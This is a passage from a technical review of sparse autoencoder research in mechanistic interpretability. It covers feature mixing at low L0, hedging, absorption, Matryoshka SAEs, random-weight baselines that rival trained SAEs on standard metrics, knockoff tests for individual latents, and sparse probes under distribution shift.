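Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ are both active, with strengths 1 and 0.8, and the SAE may use only one latent for them. If it uses a correct atom for feature $i$, feature $j$ is missing from the reconstruction and the squared error is $0.8^2=0.64$. Now tilt the atom slightly towards $j$, so that it points along $f_i+\varepsilon f_j$. For strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ the error becomes

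$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx m_j^2-2\varepsilon m_i m_j$$

A tilt of $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers the error when the SAE leaves feature $j$ out from 0.64 to 0.485. It raises the error on inputs where feature $i$ is active alone, but only by $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, or about 0.01. The reduction is about 16 times the increase at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 160 times at $\varepsilon=0.01$, because the reduction shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the increase in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. So as long as the SAE sometimes has to leave feature $j$ out, even if rarely, a small enough tilt lowers the average error.

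This is the main idea of a theorem that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more than $K$ active features, the correct dictionary for a TopK SAE with $K$ active latents is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent moves away from it even when training starts there.

The theorem covers a simplified SAE with no biases and each encoder direction equal to its atom. Taken literally, its negative result also applies to a TopK SAE whose $K$ equals the true average number of active features, since some inputs will have more than that. BatchTopK can avoid this by giving those inputs more latents.

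The theorem also doesn't quite match the experiments. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, yet the trained latents stayed clean when correlation was zero. The difference is probably due to the theorem leaving out the bias. A bias can add the average amount of a left-out feature to every reconstruction, so tilting an atom helps only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active. This would also explain the negative pieces, which the theorem's calculation does not produce.

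### Misleading plots and a test for L0

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. On the 50-feature data, this method would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. Even at an L0 of 1, where the trained atoms bore little resemblance to the true features, the trained SAE had the lower error. In these data, changing L0 also changes the dictionary, and therefore what the latents mean, but the plots show only a tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy.

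Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If a frequent feature leaks into many atoms, those atoms all become a little more alike. Two atoms that each contain 0.3 of the same extra direction, for instance, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 where it should be 0. The test averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms:

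$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a linear probe must recognise a concept from only a few latents. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just before the steep rise. On layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

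Most publicly available SAEs with a recorded L0 are below 100. If the Gemma results are typical, many of them contain mixed atoms, and raising the latent for a mixed atom would push several features at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the test is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. There may be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed. The test also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. If a language model gives related concepts similar directions, the least similar atoms may not be the correct ones.

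### Too few latents

An SAE can have the right L0 and still lack latents for some features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. Ideally the latent would represent only one feature. It did so when the features were independent, and the bias accounted for the second feature's average. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent mixed in some of the second, and when the two tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Low-L0 mixing is closely related, because in both cases the SAE lowers its error by reconstructing several features imperfectly.

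Suppose the first feature is active alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with the second on 10 per cent, always with strength 1. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has an average squared error of 0.10. Without a bias, the error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards the second feature. In the experiments, a stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing, because the second feature never occurs alone and the tilted latent is therefore active on the same inputs as the untilted one. A strong enough L1 penalty did prevent mixing when the features were merely correlated.

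To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They expected the old atoms to lose any parts of features that now had their own latents. To test this, they measured how far each old atom shifted along the new atoms' directions and subtracted the shift along random directions. Hedging was most severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased with size but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

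### Absorption

A wider dictionary makes a different distortion worse. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" is never active without the feature for "starts with S". Give each feature its own perpendicular direction of length 1. On the word "short", two correct latents both have the value 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. The SAE could instead turn off the "starts with S" latent for this one word and use a single atom that points halfway between the two directions. That atom needs a value of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ to rebuild the same input exactly:

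| Input | Correct latents ("starts with S", "short") | L1 | Combined atom for "short" | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

A ReLU encoder can produce the code with the lower L1 penalty by subtracting the "short" direction from the "starts with S" direction, so that the two parts cancel on the word "short". Training can reach this code gradually because every intermediate step lowers the penalty. Halfway, when the "starts with S" latent has a value of 0.5 on "short", the L1 penalty is 1.62. Under TopK, the combined atom instead frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

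*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and proved a version of the result. Its proof does not fix the length of the atoms, so the penalty there falls from 2 to 1. On synthetic data with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was present. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

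First letters are a convenient test in a language model because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes to read the first letter of a word from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. No SAE matched the probes' F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and gives few false positives.

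In one SAE, for example, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activated instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants of that word. Its atom pointed about a fifth as much in the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's atom, but it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is. It therefore supplied about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

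The language model also used that contribution. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's atom, zeroing the latent no longer had much effect.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds for Gemma and some for Llama and Qwen models, with both L1 and TopK training. Sparser and wider SAEs had more of it. The count is probably too low, because it ignores cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction. Someone inspecting latent 6510's strongest examples would see only words with S and have no reason to suspect a gap. Gaps like this would be serious in a latent meant to flag deception.

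Absorption and hedging pull the choice of dictionary size in opposite directions:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Lower reconstruction error | A sparser code |
| Features at risk | Any correlated features | Features where one implies the other |
| Worse in | Small dictionaries | Large dictionaries |
| Effect | A second feature leaks into a latent's encoder and atom | A general latent is silent on exceptions, and specific atoms contain its direction |

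### Split and combined concepts

A general latent can also disappear. When a latent splits, a large SAE has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This isn't always a problem. One Gemma SAE had separate latents for words with a capital L and words with a small l, and anyone who wants all words with L can use both. But if the language model itself uses the general concept, no single latent represents it any more.

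Composition happens even when the factors are independent. If each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, six latents can describe the pictures with two active at a time, for instance "red" and "triangle". Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. A sparse objective will therefore favour a "red triangle" latent once the dictionary has room for it. With ten colours and ten shapes, covering every combination takes 100 latents instead of 20, so composition is most likely when there are few combinations or the dictionary is very large.

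### Direction and activity can come apart

Better optimisation and more data would not remove these distortions if the objective rewards them. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) makes this argument in general form by analysing the objective for unlimited data. It considers how much of the input lies far enough along a direction to exceed the sparsity threshold. Merging and splitting follow directly from that quantity. Absorption and differences between seeds arise in sequence, because each atom the SAE learns changes what is left for the others to explain.

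The paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activity, meaning the inputs on which it is active. In the absorption example above, the "starts with S" latent has exactly the right atom but is inactive on "short". The "short" latent is active on exactly the right inputs, but its atom is a mixture. A score that compares atoms would therefore pass only the first latent, and a score that compares activity would pass only the second.

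The two kinds of recovery coincide in what the paper calls structured event regimes. This happens, for example, when a single feature dominates each event the SAE has to explain, or when overlapping features form a regular simplex, in which all directions are equally far apart, like three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane. Outside these regimes, the objective can prefer directions that help reconstruction but are not features. A single ReLU encoder may also be unable to switch a latent on and off at the right inputs, even when the atom is correct. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise proves recovery only under conditions on how sparse the features are and how many latents the SAE has.

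Training does not always find the solution that the objective prefers. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 runs on synthetic data with 256 features, and most runs produced neither the true features nor the predicted mergers. Reconstruction was nearly as good as possible, but only 0.42 per cent of possible matches between runs and features occurred, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. Merging never appeared, even when every feature belonged to a pair in which one implied the other. Because the codes were much denser than those the theory describes, the result limits where the theory's predictions apply more than it contradicts them.

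### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary but add up several reconstruction errors. One uses only the first few latents, the next uses a longer stretch, and the last uses all of them:

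$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full objective has an extra term that revives inactive latents.)

This discourages absorption. Suppose the innermost level contains only the "starts with S" latent and the input is the word "short". If the latent is active, the inner reconstruction misses one direction and has a squared error of 1. If it is silent, the inner reconstruction misses both directions and has a squared error of 2. Absorption would now add 1 to the reconstruction error while reducing the L1 penalty by 0.59, and that penalty usually has a small weight.

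On synthetic data with a hierarchy of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that general latents in a Matryoshka SAE stayed active alongside specific ones, while those in an ordinary SAE did not. They also trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on female words and names, but its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other designs and did better at probing and at removing a chosen concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

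Nesting also causes hedging, because the innermost level is itself an SAE with very few latents. In the example with a 17-degree lean, a lone "starts with S" latent would pick up part of "short" for the same reason. *Feature Hedging* found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing the weight on each level, but could not eliminate either problem. Nesting doesn't stop an SAE from dropping small details either. *HiPACE* (2026) considers an SAE whose innermost atom already represents the general feature. Giving a specific detail of size $\alpha$ its own active latent reduces squared error by $\alpha^2$ but adds $\lambda$ under an L0 penalty, so dropping the detail gives a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\alpha^2$.

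Another approach changes the sparsity term. L1 and TopK apply to each input separately, and *C²R* (2026) proves that, in a model with two latents, such terms favour splitting and absorption whenever reconstruction is equally good. The paper adds a penalty that compares the codes of different inputs in a batch, to encourage one latent to represent a whole feature.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and vary between runs. They train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, keep the smallest set of general latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the estimated effect on the model's next-word predictions, and train again with those latents' encoder directions frozen. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. SAEs built around these latents scored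 better on several standard benchmarks. However, their repeated selection is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs, because each round starts with the directions selected in the previous one.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Researchers who use small synthetic datasets can easily fix one distortion and miss the others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore combines several sources of distortion in one benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, many are correlated, and all are linear directions, as SAEs assume. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that an SAE for a real language model will also have fewer latents than there are features.

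Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents, with a best average F1 of about 0.88, and their atoms matched the true directions best, but they reconstructed the data poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the data better but their latents became slightly less accurate, as expected from the smaller experiments.

Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction of all the designs but poor latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed these SAEs for hierarchical features. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further but the latents got worse, apparently because the SAEs used accidental overlaps between directions. Nelson and colleagues used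 a similar search that made codes more stable on synthetic data, but their dictionaries were already trained. Using such a search to train the dictionary seems riskier.

Linear probes trained on the same data reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained with labels, but it shows that a linear classifier could recover these features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, since nonlinear features cannot explain the gap here. Nobody knows how closely the benchmark resembles a real language model, because we cannot measure how many features such a model has or how strongly they are correlated.

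## Random baselines that score as well as trained autoencoders

Researchers can't compare an SAE's atoms with a language model's true features, so they judge SAEs by indirect scores. These scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well a short description predicts a latent's activity, how well a few latents identify a labelled concept, and how cleanly edits to latents change the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested these scores by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training only the rest. On most scores, at least one partly random SAE came close to a fully trained one.

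### Good reconstruction from wrong atoms

The first experiment used synthetic data with 3,200 feature directions drawn at random in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active on each input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one atom was above 0.8.

When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, yet all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most frequent features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among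 the most frequent.

A rough calculation shows how wrong atoms can reconstruct inputs well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given input typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the input's squared length. If each of 20 atoms removes only half that share, 6 per cent, of what remains, together they explain $1-0.94^{20}$, or 71 per cent, of the input's squared length.

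The failures reflect problems with training more than limits on what these SAEs can represent. Any code that TopK produces also satisfies BatchTopK's looser limit, so BatchTopK could have used the true dictionary, but training didn't find it. Results also vary between studies. Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka recovered the true directions worst of their four designs on SynthSAEBench, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka atoms matched those directions best.

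Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data, with correlated features, would only be harder. But interference between features may already make their data harder than a language model's activations. When 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, interference alone makes about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one. The same calculation at the size of their main SAE for a real model, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, gives about five such features.

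### Three partly random autoencoders

For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random initial directions and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction.
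- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, which largely settles when each latent is active. The thresholds and the atoms still learn.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training. After 5 per cent of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, even though most of its atoms had barely changed direction.

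The probing score measures how accurately a concept can be detected in new examples using only the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without that concept. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about people, places and things. For example, an edit that replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

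These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the random baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the trained SAE scores 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures. The baseline probing score comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, and the other two come from the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder. The body of the paper gives the soft-frozen decoder's interpretability as 0.88 rather than 0.87.

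An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to make the intended change but leave every other fact intact. The frozen decoder's 0.55 therefore indicates almost no useful editing. Only layer 12 gives an informative comparison because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the trained SAEs also scored close to 0.5 at the study's two other sites, a later Gemma layer and a layer of Llama-3-8B.

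"Match" is also a little too strong for the results as a whole. Across layers, models and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The other comparisons don't show that trained SAEs and the baselines are equal, since a real difference can easily go undetected with three seeds.

Still, many of the gaps are small compared with the noise in the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored one fixed SAE for the same Gemma layer and found that two SAEs scored once each would need to differ by 0.035 on single-latent probing, or by 0.016 on interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also found two benchmark scores that can fall as an SAE trains. On synthetic data, an SAE built from exactly correct features ranked below 11 of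 35 trained SAEs on one of these scores.

As with MCC, a large dictionary can do well at probing partly by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that larger untrained SAEs for the image model CLIP matched human-labelled concepts better than smaller ones, so it scores each trained SAE by its gain over an untrained one. Probing may not need a trained SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary from a language model's unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into scores for possible next tokens. This dictionary reached 92 to 100 per cent of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Its directions aren't random, however, because the language model learned the matrix during training.

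### How a latent earns a good label

Cunningham and colleagues scored a description by how well it predicted the strength of a latent's activity. Newer methods usually use a simpler test of whether the description predicts if the latent is active at all. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they gave a language model up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, and the model wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5.

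This procedure can give a high score to a description that is far too broad. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, all of them about a single football club, and its description is "sport", which fits one passage in 100. The judge accepts all 50 activating passages and wrongly accepts an average of 0.5 of the 50 random ones, for a score of 99.5 per cent. But among 10,000 ordinary passages, about 100 would fit the description and only one would activate the latent.

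Even an accurate description of a latent may describe something the network doesn't use. The test compares the latent's activity with text, and a latent could track a regularity in text that no later layer responds to. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "deadline" is easy to describe whether or not the model uses its direction.

This score doesn't depend on the atom either, which makes the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88 less surprising. Its atoms stay near random directions, but its encoder can still learn useful detectors, and the encoder determines when each latent is active. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for interpretability, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

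Harder test passages can separate SAEs from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, found that its usual naming score did not distinguish SAE latents from neurons or random directions. It then scored all three on passages written for a different feature's name, where a selective latent should score near zero. SAE latents scored 2 to 4 per cent, while neurons and random directions scored 36 to 66 per cent because they were active on almost any text.

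### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so a repeated token produced a different input each time.

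The descriptions were scored by fuzzing, in which a language model sees a passage with certain tokens marked and must judge from the description whether those tokens activate the latent. At the largest model size, SAEs for the trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

The noise control suggests that the good scores come from the consistent starting vector a random network still gives each word, which lets an SAE find latents for individual words. Random layers can preserve this structure. If an input is a sparse combination of atoms, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has new atoms but the same sparse code. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks may make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine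 which effect matters more in the transformers.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks that the average interpretability score misses. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low when the latent responds to one token and higher when it responds to many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model but tended to stay low in the random models, as one would expect from latents for single words. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too.

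### What the frozen baselines imply

A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by 37 degrees, which allows more learning than it may seem to. In 2,304 dimensions, a random atom is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but turning that far toward the feature can raise their cosine similarity to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen atom being able to reach a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but partial alignment might be enough for a successful edit.

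They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the alignment with a perpendicular feature at 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So these scores don't require atoms that point along the true features, though atoms that lean towards those features may still help. Shi and colleagues add that none of the baselines is entirely random, because training still updates the biases, the thresholds and whichever matrix isn't frozen.

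Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. The evidence supports their conclusion because SAEs can score well with atoms that cannot match the features, so a high score does not guarantee recovery. Showing that trained SAEs have learned nothing useful would take much more evidence, because two SAEs can have the same score for different reasons. The fully trained SAE might have recovered many features that don't raise its scores on these tests.

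### Tests that trained autoencoders clearly win

Board games provide a more demanding test because the right answers are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. The lists never show the board, so a model has to infer the pieces' positions from the moves.

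The coverage score is calculated by finding the latent that best detects each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaging those latents' F1 scores. Board reconstruction tests whether the positions in one set of games can be rebuilt using only latents that were right at least 95 per cent of the time in another set.

| Chess model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
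| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The trained model's SAE scores much higher, although the probes show that it misses much of what the model represents. Shi and colleagues point to a useful check in the same study. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, reconstruction still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. The score fell to 0.01 when those squares were excluded. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas rare words often correspond to concepts. Chess probably also differs because a random network can pass along a word's identity but can't work out a chess position.

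Trained atoms have also outperformed random ones on a language task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They edited a few latents to make the model behave as if it had been given a prompt with different names or a different word order. SAEs trained on sentences of this kind did much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen random atoms. But SAEs trained on general web text only matched the frozen ones. Although that comparison favours the frozen SAEs, which were trained only on task sentences, it is still a poor result for general-purpose SAEs, where edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

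On synthetic data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK SAE's atoms as the starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. With 100 true factors, this start gave an MCC of 0.87 on shifted data, compared with 0.30 when starting from random atoms. The random start needed about 50 rounds of training to reach the level the SAE start reached in five. The advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more factors, where neither start led to a good dictionary.

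### A sparse autoencoder attached to a VAE

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report another case in which a score did not reflect a problem. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to a VAE trained on dSprites or Shapes3D and gradually reduced the number of active latents from 500 to 50. MIG stayed roughly stable, even though by the end 34 per cent of the SAE's latents on dSprites and 63 per cent on Shapes3D were almost never active. With an L1 penalty, those shares were 42 and 91 per cent.

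MIG measures the VAE's ten latents, while the inactive latents are in the SAE, so one can change without the other and the result is not the paradox that the paper calls it. An inactive latent also doesn't mean a lost factor, since the images have only five or six factors and the SAE has thousands of latents. The paper's counts of latents that specialise in one factor are inconsistent as well. For dSprites with 50 active latents, one table gives 1,188 and another gives 328. The paper does support a more modest finding, that a very strict sparsity limit can leave much of a large dictionary unused even when training is designed to revive inactive latents.

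### Statistical tests for individual latents

A researcher can't tell from an SAE's average scores which of its latents to trust. Testing each latent separately can produce many false positives. Among 32,768 latents with no relation to sentiment, about 1,600 would pass a test at the usual 5 per cent level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social emotions in the brain of a dead fish. It argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives.

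Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a method called Model-X knockoffs. For each latent it creates a fake copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real latents and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is its weight for latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the knockoff, the test statistic is

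$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with $W_j\ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

This aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10 per cent.

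Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 of the latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had equally large negative values, because a twelfth would have raised the estimate to 13/129, just over the 10 per cent limit.

The paper treats the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support this. A latent may go unselected because its signal is weak, or because another latent already supplies the same information. The 10 per cent limit is also only approximate, because the knockoffs assume Gaussian latents, but a sparse latent is exactly zero on most inputs.

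"Real" in this test means that a latent helps to predict a label, whether or not the network uses it. In an SAE trained on a random transformer, a latent for the word "awful" could pass the test on film reviews, because the word itself predicts a negative label. Running the same test on a random network would show how many of the 129 discoveries require a trained network.

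## Detecting concepts in text when the data shift

A latent for "awful" can be useful for sorting film reviews even if the language model doesn't use it, as long as it still works on next year's reviews. SAEs seemed likely to help build classifiers that keep working when the data shift. A linear probe gives some weight to every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental cues, such as negative reviews in its training set tending to be shorter. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to pick up such cues, and people can read the latents' descriptions and remove any that look irrelevant.

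### When a sparse rule carries over

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a theorem that formalizes part of this hope. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The correct rule fits these photographs perfectly, but so does a rule that swaps the two answers whenever the pixel is not red. The second rule mislabels every photograph with a yellow pixel. It also depends on two features, while the correct rule depends on one, so a preference for fewer features would select the correct rule.

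In the general case, each example has $n$ features, and the correct rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of them. The learner considers only rules $h$ that also use at most $k$. Let $A$ be the set of features that $f$ or $h$ uses, which has at most $2k$ members. The theorem concerns training sets of at least

$$m\ge C\,\frac{V+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ that fits all of them has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on any new data in which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as before. All other features may change in any way. $C$ is a constant, and $V$ is the VC dimension of rules on $k$ features, which is the largest number of examples that such rules can label in every possible way. The proof is short. Whether $f$ and $h$ disagree on an example depends only on the features in $A$, so they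 disagree equally often on the old data and the new, and classical learning theory already limits how often they disagree on the old.

The term $k\log n$ accounts for the search for the right features, and it is small compared with the complexity of a dense probe. For a linear rule on 20 of 131,072 latents, $V+k\log n$ is about 257, whereas a linear probe on all 4,096 dimensions of a layer has a VC dimension of 4,097. If the concept is a simple function of a few latents, a sparse probe should therefore need far fewer examples.

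The theorem gives limited protection against spurious correlations because $A$ includes the features that the learned rule uses. Suppose the past tense had matched complaints perfectly in the earlier mailbox example. "Past tense" and "complaint" would then be equally sparse rules that fit the training data equally well, so sparsity would be no reason to prefer either one. If the learned rule used tense, $A$ would contain both features, and their joint distribution would change as soon as customers began to complain in the present tense.

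Whether a rule uses few features also depends on the choice of features. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result for rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, whatever the coordinates. A linear probe is simple in this sense because it depends on one direction, even though it gives weight to every coordinate. However, the number of examples needed grows with $n$ instead of $\log n$. When examples are plentiful, the theory gives little reason to expect a sparse probe on latents to beat an ordinary one.

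An experiment with US census data shows the benefit of sparsity when the features have fixed meanings. Aaronson and colleagues used logistic regression with L1 penalties of different strengths to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from up to 711 columns of data. They trained the models on Californians and tested them on Texans. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which give both income groups equal weight.

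| Columns used | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

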